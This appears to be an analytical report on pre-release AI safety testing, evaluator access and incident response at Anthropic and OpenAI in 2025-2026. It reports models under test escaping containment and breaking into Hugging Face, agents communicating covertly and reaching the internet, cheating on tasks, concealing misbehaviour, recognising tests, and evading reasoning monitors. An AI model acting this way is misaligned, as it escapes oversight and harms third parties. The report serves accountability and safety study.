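In September 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that only weeks earlier AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests after that episode to improve containment, which may fully explain the decision, though the timing could suggest retaliation.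 The British government said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

Mythos 5.1 received some outside testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, reports tests by METR.

Good access can also come with conditions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, its raw reasoning, and answers to questions about the company's own evidence. In return, METR's report needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff, who could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

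### Time pressure in the Opus 4.6 tests

Anthropic is unusually frank about testing under time pressure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic mentions compressed development timelines but does not name a deadline or say who set one.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks and a bug makes 10 of them crash. An engineer in a hurry asks the model being tested to fix the problem, and the model changes the program to record each crash as a failed task. The test now runs without errors, but the model looks less capable than it is, and the engineer may not notice. A model could do this by mistake, or deliberately if it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend.

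Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. It thought models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. Relying on that lack of evidence is partly circular if Opus 4.6 helped debug the tests for such goals. But Anthropic had other evidence, including AISI's tests and reports from staff who had used the model in their work.

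In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR mostly agreed with the first reason but found significant problems with the argument, which focused on reinforcement learning even though bad goals could also arise in other stages of training.

Neither of Anthropic's reasons rules out honest mistakes, which seem more likely than sabotage. METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete solutions, for example by calling them "directionally correct". An engineer with little time might accept that description. Anthropic warned that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand.

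Some errors reached the published results, but there is no evidence that the model caused them. Within about a month of the release, Anthropic lowered three capability scores because better detection had found more cheating or unintended solutions. The largest correction was 0.24 percentage points.

A more important problem affected Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable of this than reported. Although the error had probably overstated the danger, it made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

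### The threshold that benchmarks could not settle

Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's rules require further safeguards for a model that can. A low enough score on a set of benchmark tasks would have ruled out this ability, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could do the whole job with the scaffolds available then or soon afterwards, but some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful one. Their view had some support, because an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Engineers need time to build better scaffolds, so a short evaluation can underestimate what a model will do a few months later.

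Sixteen people are also a small sample. If one in six of the relevant employees had disagreed, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. A larger survey would reduce that risk but would not correct a mistake that most employees shared.

METR did not think the survey would reliably detect worrying new abilities. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also argued that a model could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully replace a researcher.

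Anthropic had prepared for this uncertainty. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, and to meet the standard for models above the threshold. It was therefore committed to writing one for Opus 4.6 whatever the survey found. But it published the report on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model, so outsiders could not examine the argument before the launch.

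METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This supports the argument that companies learn from releasing a model, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to launch.

Later experience can also make a company less confident. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low for Fable 5.1, up from very low, citing its uncertainty after recent incidents.

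### What testers lose in a short window

Apollo Research did not have enough time to design a new test for Opus 4.6. It received two early versions, on 24 and 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo expected that experiments to get around this would take a long time, so it declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model.

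AISI got more definite results in its three days. It found no sabotage of safety research, but it tested only a limited number of scenarios. When AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, the model picked out the simulation 80% of the time.

A short window also limits how often evaluators can repeat a test, which matters for rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one case in n independent runs is

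1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a fault appears in 1% of runs and a usage limit allows 30 runs a day. In three days, evaluators can do 90 runs and have about a 60% chance of seeing the fault. In 20 days, they can do 600, and the chance is over 99%. Deeper access could save some of this time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can estimate its tendencies directly, instead of relying only on repeated sampling.

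Trials with human experts are harder to speed up, because someone has to recruit the participants and give them time to work. Their results can also contradict those of automated tests, so skipping a trial can leave a company with a different picture of the risk. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across Anthropic's set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and led to slightly more critical errors.

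A problem with long tasks can make a test's overall result unreliable. When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, the result depended on how METR counted cheating, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
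| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It considered none of the estimates robust. With more time, METR might have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though the model could have found new loopholes. METR instead relied partly on other scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

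A short testing period can also leave no time to repeat tests after a fix. If evaluators find a fault in an early version and the company retrains the model, they need access again to check whether the retraining worked and whether it caused new problems. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions of o3 and the final candidates, which makes such a check possible, but METR evaluated earlier versions.

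### Whether testing during training can replace the final window

Before Opus 4.6 was finished, Anthropic tested several snapshots of it, including some without safety training, and used the highest score from any of them to judge dangerous abilities. If a snapshot from a month before release cannot help someone make a weapon, and later training adds little new knowledge, the final tests mainly confirm the result.

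Testing during training makes the last few days before release less important for abilities that develop gradually and that the company already has good tests for. It also gives staff time to respond to a bad result. Some evaluators want outsiders to test during training too. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a model can cause harm before its release, an argument METR also made in 2025.

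Earlier testing is less likely to catch faults in how the finished model behaves. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, combined changes that had each looked good separately. Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strong in different areas. A company still needs to test the version it will release, with the tools and safeguards that customers will get.

Staff can do this faster if they have already built their tests and only need to look for changes. Outsiders who first see the model a week before launch do not have that advantage, but information from the company can help them catch up. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

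### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators access that did not start shortly before a launch. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

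An embedded evaluator can learn how a company's systems work and prepare tests before the final model exists. METR also wants to investigate questions that it cannot answer by testing a finished model:

- Do a company's internal incidents suggest that training is hiding evidence of worse behaviour?
- Could AI agents inside the company cause serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the company's own research?

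METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the first question matters. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught them. If a later model showed fewer problems, METR would worry that it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

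Under their agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. Each group testing for OpenAI works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the report concerned a model about to launch.

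The arrangements are also too new to show whether evaluators will get more time with each model. The companies could make this easy to check by publishing when each evaluator first received a model, which version it was and how long the work took.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one reason to please the companies, but it still depends on them for access. Bank examiners have a stronger position because they work for regulators with legal powers. If METR thinks Anthropic needs another month of testing, it can tell the company and publish its concerns, but Anthropic decides when to release the model.

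## Security warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI employees who raised concerns in 2026 had no power to make the company wait, just as METR had none at Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about the tests, and that the executives had wanted the tests done quickly so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

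OpenAI's own investigation points to a different failure, in which staff noticed signs of trouble in May and June but did not stop the work. The company says it never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the breach.

### The two employees' warnings

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the Times story. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees wrote in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures.

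The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so that part is well supported. It relies on the employees themselves for the claim that nothing followed, and they spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk. The story gives no separate source for the executives' answer and does not identify the executives, the models or the release date.

A fuller summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months and that, according to the two employees, the company ignored them or acted too slowly each time. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This does not show who received the emails.

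OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some AI development. In 凤凰网's account of the reply, he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange with the executives.

OpenAI has since confirmed a gap in its monitoring. It already had software that checked its models' reasoning for dangerous behaviour, and it used this on many training runs and most internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software was not running on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that the software's August version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because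 OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the breach.

Monitoring would have slowed the tests, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI estimates that the August system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a set of tests takes ten days and the company has no spare computers, monitoring would stretch it to twelve. Engineers would also have needed time to extend the software to the tests.

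### The signals before the breach

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, AI agents communicate without permission and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | The staff who investigated |
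| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Security staff and the leaders in charge of the response |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after repairs | The company does not say who approved this |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
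| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and find its connection to the break-in | Security staff, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

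### Who could have stopped the work

OpenAI has not said which team noticed the problem in May or whether that team could have halted the training. Stopping a large training run is expensive, although the company might have been able to close the gap without stopping everything. Waiting meant that training continued with the gap open, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. This may have made the main model more likely to do so in July.

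Stopping the test on 27 June should have been an easier decision, because OpenAI would have lost only the results of one run, which it could have repeated. The on-call staff only "advised" that the test did not have to stop, so somebody else may have made the final decision. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have taken the alert for a normal part of the test, since a test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like an attack.

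Stopping work at every alert might have been worthwhile, even if false alarms wasted a lot of money. Suppose that each stop costs $50,000 and that one alert in 100 is as serious as this one (both numbers are invented). Stopping every time would then cost $5 million for each serious incident. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

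The best opportunity came between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI had taken the affected system offline, senior people were handling the incident, and the tests had already stopped. Keeping the tests stopped for another week would have delayed some measurements, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a launch depended on those measurements.

The leaders did not know enough to see why they should wait. OpenAI writes that they did not know that the agents had improvised a way to communicate, or what this meant. But one OpenAI team had noticed the communication in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert found it again eight days before the leaders opened their incident.

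No one team was responsible for the danger as a whole. The company later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A research team could see it as a model behaving oddly, while a security team could see it as a technical fault.

OpenAI learned of its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Its staff had the power to act once they understood what had happened. They stopped the tests soon after the alert on 19 July, and by 25 July the company had ended all work with the main model.

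### Whether a release date was to blame

The model most responsible for the breach had no release deadline, which is the main objection to blaming one. OpenAI describes it as an internal research prototype that only a small number of staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and customers could already use it by the time the report came out.

OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model" on 21 July, but said a week later that it had never intended to release it. The later account suits the company better, partly because European reporting duties may not cover a model that never goes on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. But OpenAI repeated that account in its August report, when several states were already asking questions and a false statement would have been a serious legal risk.

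A deadline could still have mattered indirectly. The emails date from months before the breach, so the executives may have been thinking of GPT-5.6 Sol or another model close to release. If they rejected extra monitoring to get that model out on time, the monitoring would still have been missing when staff began testing the prototype. This would reconcile the Times story with OpenAI's account, but it depends on a guess about which models the emails concerned.

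OpenAI gives another reason for the gap, writing that it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use of its models because it considered these the most dangerous. If so, it misjudged the risk of testing, and a later release date might not have corrected that.

Competition may have influenced the company's priorities even without a specific deadline. Five people told reporters that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some concluded from talks with leaders and directors that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Most of the complaints concerned spies and the theft of secrets, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied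 that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the security programme is working.

Poor incident response is the best-documented cause. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it handled and passed on early warning signs "also contributed". Those weaknesses explain much of what went wrong in May, June and early July, whether or not a deadline played a part. This explanation is also convenient for executives, because it focuses attention on procedures and on-call staff rather than the people who set priorities.

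The deadline therefore plausibly explains why OpenAI was not watching its tests closely, but it poorly explains why OpenAI let them continue after staff had seen signs of trouble. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff in June were worried about a launch. The full emails, with dates and the names of the models, could change this judgement. They may become public, since Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena and 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

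### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". The two-week training pause it announced in August served the same purpose. That month, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one source in a news story carried by AsiaOne.

| Protection | Position in late August 2026 |
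|---|---|
| Monitoring during training and tests | Required when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, use tools |
| Alerts at any hour | In use, with staff expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes |
| Stronger isolation of risky work | Partly in place, with some work still paused until it met the new standard |
| Rules on what staff must report, who responds, and who can stop or restart a run | In preparation |
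| A way to halt tests across the whole company | In development |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | Expanding |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change to how people make these decisions. In June, staff let a test continue after an alert because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they can continue a test after a severe alert only if they establish that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert had counted as severe.

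The rule also makes it easier for a junior employee to stop work that a senior colleague wants to finish, because the employee can follow a procedure instead of having to win an argument. But the rule applies only after an alert, and the two employees who wrote to executives were worried that the monitoring needed to produce alerts was missing. They needed someone with the authority to delay the tests until it was in place, and OpenAI's published plans include much less about that kind of warning.

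### The escape in September

On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions again. It reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

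OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem than in July, when it took about a week to detect the breach. But two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes staff are supposed to have, so the human procedure evidently failed, as the automatic one had. Perhaps nobody received the alert, or the people who did could not or would not stop the run.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for a second time. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades the company had made since July had proved insufficient. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it also found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed.

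A month later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the isolation of its training and tests, used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and resumed frontier training with these defences. By the company's account, the technical protections are now in place. It is less clear whether the rules on who can stop a run are working, because the new barriers do not test those rules until something gets through.

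Warnings also depend on employees being willing to report problems. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the breach investigation. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

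## Releases held back, and safeguards ready on release day

OpenAI and Anthropic have also postponed models for safety reasons, limited who could use them, or launched them with new safeguards. Outsiders hear less about these decisions than about failures, because a company may never announce a delay, and journalists can't investigate a harm that didn't happen. When a company does announce a delay, it usually supplies most of the evidence and looks good in the coverage.

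### Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with more protections than any of its earlier models. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Earlier models had needed only ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

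Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections, and was still investigating when it launched the model with them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

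| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Separate language models read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons |
| Offline monitoring | Slower and more accurate systems look for harmful conversations that the classifiers missed |
| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays people who report a reliable way around the classifiers |
| Rapid response | Staff generate many variations on a newly found attack and retrain the classifiers on them |
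| Vetted access | Organisations that Anthropic has checked can get exemptions for legitimate work |
| Protection against theft | More than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weight files are very large, this limit means a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to notice.

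Anthropic had been working on these protections for at least seven months, having announced in October 2024 that its teams were building them (Anthropic, 2026). After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to use them on its next most advanced model even if tests had not yet shown that they were necessary. It also ran an early bug bounty with the new classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so people had attacked the classifiers before Opus 4 relied on them.

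A company can add many of these measures around a finished model, which should make them quick to add. The long preparation suggests that this is true of a filter only if someone has already built a good one.

The rule helped partly because it required stronger safeguards even when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that these safeguards were compulsory for a model that reached a threshold, and also for one that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Testing takes longer to produce a clear result when a model is close to a threshold. If time ran out before the results were clear, the model still needed the safeguards to launch, which would not have been true under a rule that required proof of danger.

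Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the policy had worked as a "forcing function", because requiring safeguards before launch had pushed staff to develop them faster. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but the dates are consistent with it.

On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics objected that a company shouldn't lower a standard just before it has to meet it, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exception covered. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic reduced the requirement to what it could finish before the release, though it did not give that as its reason.

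The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed Opus 4 if the classifiers had been late, because they were ready in time.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It missed its first target of June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reports that Altman attributed the delay to researchers having done "something unexpected and quite amazing". OpenAI gave no safety reason for that delay.

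On 11 July Altman announced another delay to OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company had planned to launch the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, making the same point that "this one can't be deprecated".

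An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would do $10 million of harm a month, and that one more month of testing would find the fault four times out of five. The delay costs the company and its users $2 million. In general, the delay is worthwhile if

p × q × h × T > c

where p is the chance of a fault, q the chance that more testing finds it, h the monthly harm, T the number of months the fault would stay in use, and c the cost of waiting.

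If the company runs the model on its own servers and can fix the fault a month after launch, T is 1. The extra testing prevents an expected $400,000 of harm, so the company should launch. If people download the model and use it for two years, T is 24, the testing prevents an expected $9.6 million of harm, and the company should wait. An open model may do less harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one, but the company still can't correct its own mistake.

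OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already treated open weights differently. It says staff should tailor their tests to the access users will have. For an open model, that includes fine-tuning (training the model further), which someone with the weights could use to remove its refusals.

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late. It reported that even after its staff fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, the model did not reach the "High" threshold, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The tests therefore confirmed the original plan, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in July. Altman's announcement does not show which tests OpenAI had already planned and which it added because of the delay.

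### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. It still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it was not releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In 2025, by contrast, companies had released models without such reports.

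Access went to a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the companies put businesses critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software first, because hundreds of millions of people depend on their code. The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a tool that could find them.

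Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but it aimed to eventually let customers use models of the same class safely and at scale, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. It later opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders therefore also had a deadline, which Anthropic could not change.

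Anthropic widened access slowly. Announcements collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that the successor, Mythos 5, also went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic then withdrew it for a time and restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government approved. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to vetted organisations, but the technology was not confined entirely to a small group, since Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model.

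A limited release leaves organisations outside the programme without help finding their own flaws, and it gives the largest technology companies an early advantage from the model. Whether the limited release was worthwhile depends mainly on how many serious flaws the partners fixed before attackers got comparable tools.

Governments can also ask for a limited release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that security concerns led the Trump administration to ask OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

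### GPT-6 Astra and the pause in training

If a model reaches "Critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

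In August 2026 that rule came into play for the first time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | Paused some training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet new security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
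| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that Astra "may" meet the threshold for Critical risk, although Fortune reported that day that OpenAI had determined that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the pause came before the formal rating. It also describes the runs that OpenAI held back longest as training for future versions of Astra, so delaying them did not directly delay the version that went on sale in September.

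OpenAI delayed parts of that version's development and release. The length of the delay is unclear because the company had not announced a launch date, but only 27 days passed between its first warning about Astra and the release.

OpenAI followed its rule only in part. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter isolation, better protection of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Work that met these requirements continued. OpenAI could argue that the rule no longer required a complete halt because it had now specified the safeguards. But in April 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and two weeks before the rating it still described an update as future work. The people who wanted to continue therefore decided what "Critical standard" meant when it had to be applied.

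Still, Astra had substantial new safeguards on release day. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking task was too hard, as its models had in July. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results partly reflect changes to the model's training, which a company can rarely make in the last week before release.

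OpenAI released Astra to customers with monitoring that can stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. The monitoring uses significant computing power, and OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI accepted a worse product at launch in exchange for more safety, whereas companies under deadline pressure usually sacrifice safeguards.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in the monitoring. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, disputes some of OpenAI's reassurances, including its claims about hidden messages in the model's reasoning. The reviewer also thinks some of the model's good behaviour could be a warning sign, because a perfect score is less comforting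 if the model can tell that it is in a test.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

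Companies can change the safety rules they write for themselves. OpenAI's framework allows it to change its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can change only the safeguards for the kind of danger concerned. It must also share information to show that it remains more careful than the rival.

OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking them in ChatGPT protects few people. But the argument is weaker if OpenAI's product is easier to use or has many more users, because a second dangerous model would add to the harm.

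Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that critics thought OpenAI was already lowering its standards to release models faster. OpenAI replied that it would make any adjustment cautiously and openly. The condition about staying ahead of the rival prevents a race to the very bottom, but still lets the least careful developer of a dangerous model set the minimum standard. OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its statements on Astra.

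When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A competitor's release could therefore make a launch easier to approve, even if OpenAI does not publicly adjust its requirements.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. A year earlier, persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-scoring category. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and other policies instead. A model's persuasion score could therefore no longer block a release under the framework.

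### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It kept the ASL-3 protections but turned several of the stronger measures planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

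Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and more powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the future requirements also seemed impossible for one company to meet, including security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

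The old rule also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Opus 4.6 had come close to one threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. The revision replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to double the pace of AI progress.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worried that the revision would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

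They also point out that the old commitment had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, made a similar point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that the promise was binding.

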